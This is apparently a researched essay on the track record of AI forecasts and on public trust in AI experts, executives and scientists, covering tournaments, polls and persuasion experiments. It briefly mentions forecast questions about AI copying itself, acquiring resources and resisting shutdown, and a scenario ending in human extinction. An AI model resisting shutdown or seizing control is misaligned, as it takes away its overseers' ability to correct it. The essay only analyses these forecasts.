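On these four questions, both groups did worse than they would have by answering 50% each time. The experts clearly did better than the other group, but the rapid improvement of language models caused all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

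Experts made bigger mistakes than superforecasters on green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Expecting slow change made the superforecasters more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

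Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the small differences between them could easily have been due to chance. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but the median still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

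FRI also checked whether the people who had been most accurate were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero.

This was a weak test, so it doesn't show that accuracy has nothing to do with judging catastrophe. Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and rough measurement pushes any correlation towards zero. Most of the questions weren't about AI. The tournament's most and least worried participants had also agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators, and if two people predict the same things for 2024, events that year can't show which of them is the better judge.

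Superforecasters' reputation also rests on questions with much earlier deadlines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell what would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a real skill, but 2100 is about 27,000 days away. (AI systems now have much the same skill. An FRI analysis in July 2026 suggested that they had drawn level with superforecasters on a changing set of questions.)

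Participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts did give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. But superforecasters did better at this task only because they were better at predicting one another. They could do that without knowing more about AI, since they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. The result is therefore weak evidence that better forecasters worry less about risk.

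### Looking for the point of dispute

If the two sides agree about the next few years, perhaps they can name a future event that would change their minds. FRI looked for such events in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It published the results in 2024, and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), followed.

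The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 experts on AI who were worried about it and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. At the start, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. After weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, so the groups still differed by a factor of more than 160.

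Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. For example, a crux might be whether an independent evaluator will find that an AI can copy itself and resist being shut down.

| | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 40% | 10% |
| Probability of catastrophe after a yes | 26% | 1% |
| Probability of catastrophe after a no | 16% | 0.02% |
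| Probability now | 20% | 0.12% |

The bottom row follows from the others. For the worried person, 0.4 × 26% + 0.6 × 16% is 20%. A yes would surprise the sceptic and make her about eight times as worried. But it would also make the worried person more worried, so the gap would widen from about 20 percentage points to 25. A no would narrow it to 16. Each also expects the other to move more. By the sceptic's own probabilities, on average the worried person will end up at 17% and she will stay where she is.

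In the real study, one of the best cruxes was a question of this kind, about whether METR or a similar body would find evidence that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants' answers implied that resolving this question would close about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap, so even the best question about the next seven years would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

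Part of the dispute was about timing. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including big falls in population and very low wellbeing, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the long run. This result makes the sceptics look less complacent, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do this decade.

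The journalist Dylan Matthews concludes that the disagreement between the two sides isn't due to a lack of information or unfamiliarity with each other's arguments, because heavy exposure to both would then have changed their views more. He is probably right about these 22 people, but they had volunteered to argue about AI for weeks, and FRI had chosen them because they disagreed. People with less settled opinions might have changed their views more.

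### Forecasts that are too slow and too fast

New evidence seems to change minds more than argument does. In 2025 FRI set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which it regularly asks new questions of several hundred AI experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. FRI has twice asked them how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. In the nine months between the two surveys, AI improved and nobody tried to persuade the participants. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

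The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts the panel made in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

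People often quote the 2050 date without mentioning that it is conditional. An expert who holds both median views gives AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The order of the two groups has also changed since 2022, when superforecasters expected advanced AI fourteen years later than the experts did, although the definition was different. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042, but they too were using a different definition, so the two projects' dates aren't directly comparable.

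Results on near-term questions suggest that the panel is too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. Four earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one.

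The same thing happened with METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete with 80% success, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In spring 2026 the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours. AI had made most of the expected gain with more than seven months of the year left, though this didn't prove the experts wrong.

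AI company leaders have usually predicted much faster progress than the experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. It also finds that about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's median therefore summarizes a wide range of opinion, and some members' forecasts may be much more accurate than the median.

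*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. The project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research in 2027, and one of the two endings is human extinction. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the numerical measures had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would happen after about three.

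The group deserves credit for publishing specific predictions and then admitting that events had moved more slowly than it predicted. But it chose the measures and did the grading, and descriptive predictions are easy to grade generously. A scenario also can't have a Brier score, because it describes one course of events without giving each event a probability. When Kokotajlo published the scenario, he thought 2028 was a better guess than 2027 for its most important step. Nothing the group could grade in early 2026 was evidence for or against the scenario's ending.

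### Four famous predictions

Well-known people rarely enter tournaments, but they do make predictions in public. Grading these predictions takes care, because a summary often differs from what the person said.

Hinton told a conference in Toronto in November 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might be ten. By 2021, software could match radiologists at reading some kinds of scan, but it couldn't do their job, so the five-year forecast was wrong. The ten years run out next month, and hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. His advice turned out worse than his forecast, because a country that had followed it would now be short of radiologists. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis and was wrong about the timing. Image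 analysis is a fair description of his expertise, but he didn't limit his advice to that.

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The six-month deadline fell in September 2025. That October, he said the 90% prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it works with. But he had originally spoken of "a world" in which this happened, and in April 2025 Google and Microsoft had said that AI wrote around 30% of their code. The prediction was wrong about software in general but may have been roughly right about Anthropic, though only Anthropic could count the lines to check.

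On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He concluded that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions about this example correctly. His defenders can say that the example had by then become part of the text that models learn from, and that a correct answer about a table isn't the same as understanding the physical world. But he chose the example to show what such models could never do, so the correct answers still count against his prediction. His broader claim, that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, has no date and so can't be graded.

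Musk said in an interview in April 2024 that if AGI means an AI "smarter than the smartest human", it would probably arrive "next year, within two years". Two years later, in April 2026, the best AI on METR's measure could reliably complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. AI was already better than any human at some things, but not at everything the smartest people do. His prediction was wrong, as was the one he made in 2020, when he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years.

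None of the four gave a probability, so the size of their mistakes depends on how we interpret their words. If Hinton's "completely obvious" meant 95%, his five-year forecast scores 0.90. If Musk's "probably" meant 60%, his forecast scores 0.36, a mild error. LeCun's "never" expresses certainty, so his forecast scores 1.

These cases are weak evidence about which camp predicts better, because people remember predictions that were bold, came from someone famous and failed in an amusing way. If someone gets 32 of 40 predictions right, a critic can still quote the eight failures, and an admirer can quote only the successes. Famous successes mislead in the same way. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, at least one of them will probably get all ten right and attract attention for it. A fair grader would list every dated prediction a person made over several years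 before checking how any of them turned out. Tournaments do this automatically, since everyone answers the same questions and nobody can withdraw an answer later.

### From capability to catastrophe

Nearly all of the graded forecasts are about how capable AI will become, which is only one part of a p(doom) estimate. Someone who predicted benchmark results well in 2025 deserves some trust about what AI will be able to do in 2028, and LeCun's mistake about the table is a reason to discount his next claim about what language models can't learn. But neither record is much evidence about whether a very capable AI would obey its makers.

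In May and June 2026, the LEAP panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert forecast is 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Events up to 2030 will show which scenario was closer to the truth, but not whether the probability given for it was right.

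Low-probability forecasts are hard to grade even when there are many events. Suppose there were a hundred separate dangers, each with a true probability of 5%. A forecaster who said 5% every time would expect an average Brier score of 0.0475, and one who said 0.1% every time would expect 0.0499. The second forecaster would understate each danger by a factor of fifty and still get almost the same score. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to grade because there is only one event.

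The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters gave it 1%. If it happens, the experts will look much better, because they gave it nine times the probability. If it doesn't, the superforecasters will look only slightly better, because the two groups gave that outcome similar probabilities, 91% and 99%.

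Even if the AI experts proved clearly right about AGI, most of their disagreement with superforecasters about extinction would remain. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 then rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. A reader who thinks superforecasters have been too slow to see what AI can do has good reason to prefer their 1% to their 0.2%, but needs another argument to accept the experts' 6%.

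## Surveys and experiments on whom the public believes

Few people compare forecasting records before deciding whom to believe about AI. They hear a chief executive, a professor or a former employee on the news, and their opinion of the speaker may affect whether they believe the claim. Americans tell pollsters that they trust scientists more than executives. But a few researchers have tested whether a message persuades more people when it is attributed to someone else, and in the experiments closest to this subject, changing the source made almost no difference.

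### Scientists, executives and politicians

In May 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 American adults for the Washington AI Network, a forum for companies, officials, academics and journalists. According to the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, the highest share for any group. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", and 34% trusted them "not at all".

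The 54% for scientists and 13% for executives can't be compared directly, so they don't establish that four times as many people trust scientists. The first figure combines the two most favourable answers, while the second counts only the top one. The network's announcement doesn't give the share who trusted executives "some". The combined figure for executives must be at least 13% and, since scientists came first, below 54%, so the gap in trust could be small or large.

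Morning Consult also asked whose judgment people would trust more on AI regulation, an AI company's chief executive or their own member of Congress. Respondents preferred their member of Congress by 34% to 26%, and 40% weren't sure. Among the 18% of respondents who use AI several times a day, 44% preferred the executive and 34% their member of Congress.

| | AI executive | Member of Congress | Not sure |
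|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 26% | 34% | 40% |
| Use AI several times a day | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| Everyone else | about 22% | about 34% | about 44% |

The heaviest AI users chose Congress as often as everyone else did, but they were unsure half as often and chose the executive twice as often. With only about 270 of them, their ten-point preference for executives could be chance, though the difference between them and everyone else is too big to be. The poll also can't show whether using AI makes people trust the companies or whether people who trust the companies use AI more.

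The network published the results on the day of its annual gala, which Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies sponsored. The figures on trust are unflattering to AI executives, so the sponsors' interests don't explain them well. Other parts of the announcement suit the sponsors better, such as the network's description of opposition to AI data centres as "movable", because 47% of respondents opposed them at first but only 24% did after hearing a list of benefits that included lower electricity bills and 500 local jobs. The network offers the full results only to journalists, so most readers can't check how the questions led up to that answer.

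*The Strange New Politics of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a Pew finding that 76% of Americans have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. That is higher than Morning Consult's 54%, but Pew asked about scientists' intentions, while Morning Consult asked about their power to make decisions. Someone can trust scientists' intentions and still want elected politicians to decide.

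### Nine technology leaders

In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the research company Generation Lab published a poll of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. It asked whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI, and a majority said no for all nine. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* reports that distrust was highest for Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company that works for governments, at 81%, and lowest for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, at 65%. Amodei's figure was 76%.

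News reports disagree about how many young people distrust Altman. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* says about 75%, while *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) says 69%. The lower figure is almost certainly correct, because TechSpot reports that 31% trusted Altman, a higher share than for anyone except Nadella, and Financial Express also puts distrust of him at around 70%.

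Respondents seem to have had only two options, since the shares who trusted and distrusted Nadella add up to 100%, as do Altman's. Morning Consult's respondents could say they weren't sure, and 40% did when asked to choose between an executive and Congress. Some of the young people who "distrust" Amodei may never have heard of him, so a gap of a few points between two executives means little. Still, if warning about AI made a leader much more trusted, Amodei should have done better than Huang, who wants AI to advance faster, but he did slightly worse.

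Gallup (2026) found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, the largest rise in any age group. Young adults' distrust of the nine leaders may partly reflect their view of AI itself. But Gallup also reports that most Americans of all ages have little or no trust in businesses' use of AI.

In CNBC's poll on who should set the rules for AI, 40% chose the federal government, 36% chose an independent expert body, and 8% wanted no regulation. Lahiri, in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, writes that "only" 36% chose the expert body, but it came a close second to the federal government.

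CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 American adults why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine or to make everyday tasks simpler. Many people must therefore have believed the companies had both selfish and generous motives, which is probably more accurate than believing they had only one kind.

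### Trusting someone to act and believing what they say

Most questions in these polls are about what leaders will do or whether they should make decisions, but a person who hears a claim about AI has to judge whether it is true. She might not trust Altman to release a new model responsibly, but still believe him when he says that it can break into computer networks. Her distrust could even make his warning more convincing, if she thinks he would rather hide the danger. She might also trust a professor to behave honourably but doubt that he knows anything about OpenAI's unreleased models.

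A single score for trust can hide whether people doubt AI companies' motives or their ability. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured trust in the AI industry by asking how much people trusted companies as a part of AI systems, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. The second question is about motives and the third is about ability, but the study averages the answers. A respondent who thinks the companies are greedy but competent can therefore get the same score as one who thinks they are well-meaning but incompetent. If a company announced that its safeguards worked, the first respondent might suspect it was lying, while the second might think it was honestly mistaken.

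*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) describes a similar distinction that Yang and colleagues drew in 2023, between trusting a technology because it works and trusting its developers because of their intentions and values. Yang and colleagues found that people's trust in scientists to act responsibly was related to their support for developing AI. This doesn't show that those people would believe a scientist who told them AI was dangerous.

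People's behaviour may not match what they say about trust. In Morning Consult's poll, only 16% trusted AI "a lot" to provide accurate information, but 28% had asked a chatbot about a symptom or a medicine in the past week, and about a quarter had acted on an AI's answer without checking it elsewhere. A patient may still follow advice from a source she says she doesn't much trust, particularly when no other source is available.

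### AI scientists and climate scientists

The most detailed evidence on what Americans think of AI researchers comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared attitudes to AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The researchers used 13 statements, which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These statements measure five factors:

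- credibility, which includes competence and trustworthiness
- prudence, which includes avoiding unintended consequences
- freedom from bias
- self-correction, such as catching mistakes and preventing fraud
- benefit, both to the country and to the respondent

The questions about AI and about science in general were answered by 1,555 adults in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025. Another 1,538 answered the questions about climate science in November 2023. On the combined scale, AI scientists scored significantly worse than climate scientists and scientists in general. The table shows average scores for some of the statements, and higher scores are more favourable.

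| Statement | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.37 |
| Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.50 | 3.87 |

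Americans think AI scientists are nearly as competent as climate scientists and just as good at catching mistakes. Their doubts about AI scientists are mostly about character and consequences. Walter and colleagues attribute the difference between the fields to unintended consequences, on which AI scientists got their lowest score in both years. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap with climate scientists is almost as large for trustworthiness (0.65) as for unintended consequences (0.66). The gap with scientists in general is larger for trustworthiness than for unintended consequences.

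People who give AI science a low score for unintended consequences may still believe what AI scientists say. Hinton himself thinks that his field may produce something nobody intended, and these respondents may agree with him. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that 69.5% thought the use of AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% thought it would have valuable ones.

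Eom and colleagues also grouped people by their general attitude to science, using a measure that includes trust in its methods and willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions. Of those with the most favourable attitude, 36.6% thought AI would be highly beneficial for society, compared with 18.0% of those with the least favourable. The two groups differed little on risk, with 48.4% and 52.9% respectively calling AI very or extremely risky for society.

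The term "AI scientists" in the Annenberg study is also ambiguous. Some respondents may have pictured professors in laboratories, while others pictured company executives such as Altman. If the public doesn't distinguish between the two, its opinion of executives may lower the professors' ratings.

Politics influences these ratings less than it influences attitudes to climate science. In 2025 the gap between liberals and conservatives was 0.28 points for AI scientists and 0.85 for scientists in general, compared with 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. Ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in ratings of climate science, but 2% of the variation in ratings of AI science in 2025. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter says that AI has not become a partisan issue in the United States, "at least not yet". Levy's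 worry that people use tests of expertise to defend the side they already trust therefore applies less to AI than to climate change, at least while most people have not taken a side on AI. But the latest of these ratings date from February 2025, and AI has since become a much bigger political subject.

### Experiments that change the speaker

Polls measure how much people trust types of speakers in general, while an experiment can test whether the speaker affects belief in a specific claim. The ideal experiment would randomly attribute the same statement about AI risk to a chief executive, an academic or a former employee of an AI company. Any difference in how many people believed the statement would then be due to the speaker. No published experiment appears to have done this.

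Field's experiment on AI researchers happened to use the right kinds of author. Russell is an academic, Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, and Aschenbrenner used to work at OpenAI. But each had written a different text, so even a large difference in readers' reactions could have been due to the arguments. The research in *Paper Summary*, on warning Americans and Dutch people about AI and extinction, has the same weakness. Its media items included a video of Elon Musk and a CNN report on the physicist Stephen Hawking, and the two men gave different warnings.

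Other researchers varied only the content of the message, so their results can help campaigners decide what to talk about but not who should say it. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, summarized in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and some about benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms, which worried people more throughout. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in a test of messages on 1,063 people, warnings about jobs and children mobilized them most and warnings about extinction least.

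In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied the source of a short text about AI and the environment. They randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four read a text that was either positive or negative and came from either a scientist or a journalist, and the fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The group that read nothing averaged 8.5, and the table shows how far each text moved people from that average.

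| | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content shifted people's views by 20 to 30 points, and the source shifted them by two points at most. The source also had little effect on support for regulation or subsidies. It made a statistically significant difference to only one of more than a dozen outcomes, the preference for refrigerators with AI. A difference that large would occur by chance about once in 28 comparisons, so it probably doesn't reflect a real effect.

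Comparing a scientist with a journalist was a fairly weak test of whether the messenger matters. The scientist reported her own findings and the journalist reported scientists' findings, so both texts relied on scientific authority. Neither speaker stood to gain from being believed. Readers might have reacted differently if the positive text had come from the head of a company that builds data centres. Brodeur and colleagues cite one earlier experiment on home heating, by Hafner and colleagues, that compared four messengers who varied in knowledge and trustworthiness. There too, the messenger made no difference while the wording did.

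A second experiment tested whether a message persuades people less when it is credited to an AI than to a human expert. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI model had written all the messages. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and gave the rest no author. Most people believed the label (94.6% of those shown the AI label and 89.3% of those shown the human one). On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

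The experiment can't rule out a small advantage for the human label of up to 2.9 points, nearly a third of the average effect of reading a message. Among older participants, the AI label did reduce persuasion by about three points. But Gallegos and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people preferred news and health messages by human authors, and if people followed these stated preferences, the labels should have had a larger effect.

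One likely reason is that the messages contained evidence and arguments. A reader who can follow an argument for paying student athletes doesn't need to rely much on its author. The researchers had also chosen subjects on which few people have firm opinions, and both labels described the source as an expert. Claims about AI risk often come without any argument. If someone says on television that there is a 10% chance of extinction, viewers can judge only the speaker. The source could matter a great deal for claims like this, which neither experiment tested.

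The missing experiment should also vary what the speaker says. An executive's motive gives listeners a reason to doubt his assurance that AI is safe, but a warning from him might be a statement against his own interest. With three speakers who each either warn or reassure, the experiment would have six versions of the message. Gallegos and colleagues planned for about 500 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three points. At 500 people per version, the experiment would need about 3,000 people, far fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

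### Telling people how many experts agree

Climate campaigners often say that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,545 Americans on what people infer from such a number. The main results come from the 847 who received no other information. Participants imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed. At each level they rated, from 0 to 100, their own belief in human-caused climate change and the skill and bias of the scientists on each side.

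On average, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by 0.24 points, so an increase in agreement from 50% to 97% would raise belief by about 11 points. The same increase would raise the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed by about 7 points and their perceived bias by about 5. Both ratings can rise together because scientists might agree if they are good at finding the truth or if they are all biased in the same direction, and high agreement makes both more likely. Participants had in effect noticed the problem Goldman raises about the guru's followers.

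More agreement didn't persuade everyone. Its average effect was negative for 26% of participants, and 54% reported less belief at 99% agreement than at 97%. The 54% figure is probably misleading, because two more points of agreement should raise belief by only about half a point, and many people's ratings would fall just because they didn't rate the same belief identically twice. The 26% is harder to dismiss, because it comes from a statistical model of each person's answers at all five levels of agreement. Some of these people may see near-unanimity as a sign of groupthink.

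Orchinik and colleagues gave the remaining participants an additional paragraph of background. One version, which described the long history of climate science, raised belief by a further 2.4 points and made the scientists who agreed seem more skilled. Another described how institutions limit bias, but it had little effect on how biased participants thought the scientists were. An AI company that explains how it keeps its safety research honest may therefore persuade fewer sceptics than it hopes, and AI risk researchers have no long history to cite.

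No claim about AI catastrophe has anything like 97% support. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment. If people reason about AI researchers as they do about climate scientists, hearing that the field is split will make them think researchers on both sides are less skilled. A campaigner could avoid this by choosing a milder statement. In Field's survey, more than three quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Listeners would probably find that figure more persuasive, but they could easily mistake agreement that researchers should be concerned for agreement that a catastrophe is likely.

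### Declaring a conflict of interest

It seems that speakers should declare their interests, since listeners can't allow for a motive they don't know about. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how well this works in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), using an experiment unrelated to AI. Students called "estimators" saw jars of coins briefly and from a distance, guessed how much money each held, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students, the "advisers", could examine the jars closely and suggested a value to the estimators.

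The researchers paid some advisers according to how accurate the estimator's guess was. They paid the others more if the guess was high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Only some of the estimators with these advisers learned how their adviser was paid. The figures below are averages, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| What the adviser earned money for | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess | Amount the estimator took off |
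|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 | $2 |
| A high guess, and the estimator didn't know | $20 | $17 | $3 |
| A high guess, and the estimator knew | $24 | $18 | $6 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $4 more than advisers without one. When the estimators knew about the conflict, the advisers added another $4. These estimators were more suspicious, but they took off only $3 more than estimators who hadn't been told. Disclosure was supposed to protect the estimators, but it left them with higher guesses and less money, while their advisers earned more.

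Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. Some may have expected the estimators to discount their advice and raised their figures to compensate. Others may have felt that exaggerating was fair once the estimators had been warned. The estimators made a common mistake, since people tend to stay close to a number they have in mind even when they know it is unreliable. The estimators also couldn't work out from the payment rule alone how many dollars to take off.

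Public debate about AI differs from this experiment in ways that should help listeners. Each estimator heard only one adviser, whereas anyone who hears Amodei can also hear Huang or LeCun. The advisers had no public reputation to lose, while people still remind Amodei of his prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code. Concern for reputation protects listeners least on the claims that matter most, such as forecasts of extinction, because those can't be checked within six months.

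Listeners judging an AI executive also have a harder task than the estimators did. The estimators who knew about the conflict of interest knew that their adviser could gain only from a high guess. An AI executive might gain from either exaggerating a danger or playing it down, so a listener who knows that the executive owns shares still doesn't know whether to adjust the executive's estimate up or down.

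The public already knows that chief executives profit from AI. If they behave like the advisers in the experiment, they may already exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, and disclosing their interests again would change little. Disclosure should matter more for academics and campaigners, whose funding is less obvious. Phuong, who warns viewers about her Google DeepMind salary, may not exaggerate at all, but the experiment suggests that her candour is a poor reason to discount her claims less.

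These findings don't favor secrecy, because a published declaration lets journalists and rivals look for bias, which no third party could do in the experiment. But the estimators did best when their adviser had no reason to exaggerate. A government that wants to know whether an AI system is safe would therefore do better to hire an evaluator with no stake in the answer than one who declares a stake. Similarly, official panels would do better to choose members without a stake than to only ask members to list their interests. Members of the public can't hire an evaluator, but when an expert declares a stake, they can look for someone without that stake who has examined the same evidence.

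## Records of who is consulted and who pays for research

Listeners can only compare experts they have heard of. Journalists choose whom to quote, legislators choose whom to invite, and funders choose whose research to pay for. These choices leave records, and several teams have counted them. The counts are good evidence of who gets heard on AI, but they rarely show whether the attention or money changed anyone's conclusions.

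### Who journalists quote

The best-known count, from before ChatGPT, is Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), which covered eight months of reporting on AI in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products and announcements, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

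This announcement also says that a third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. A later article, the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, says instead that 33% of the sources came from industry. The later version is probably right. Both articles say that industry supplied nearly twice as many sources as academia. A follow-up study, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, puts academics at around 17% of sources.

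German newspapers were more balanced. In *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026) searched ten newspapers and magazines for articles about ChatGPT and similar systems from November 2022 to April 2024, and counted 1,247 appearances by 860 speakers. People from companies made 30.1% of the appearances and people from science 29.8%. But some of the scientists worked for organizations with a stake in AI, such as Google DeepMind. When the team counted them with companies instead, companies had 34.4% and science 25.5%. That may slightly overstate the companies' lead, because the team couldn't confirm that all of these scientists worked for companies.

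The German coverage drew on many speakers rather than a few famous men, and 83% of the speakers appeared only once. Musk appeared 33 times and Altman 32, together about 5% of the total.

Lüders and colleagues also sorted the speakers they considered experts by type of knowledge. About 41% had practical experience, mostly in developing AI; 25% assessed its consequences; and 20% had scientific knowledge of how it works. The team concludes that the newspapers lacked independent assessments of the technology. Its coding rules treat people from AI developers as experts in development. Its example is Altman, who counts as an expert on language model research because he is associated with OpenAI. The 41% therefore includes executives as well as technical experts, and readers may have heard from fewer people who build the systems than that figure suggests.

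In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67% of the people The New York Times quoted in a sample of AI articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. The newspaper called people from companies "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Barakat, who works for a firm that studies the politics of technology, doesn't say how many articles she examined.

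| Coverage | From companies | From academia or science |
|---|---|---|
| Six British outlets, 2018 | 33% | about 17% |
| Ten German newspapers and magazines, 2022–24 | 30% (34% with company-tied scientists) | 30% (26% without them) |
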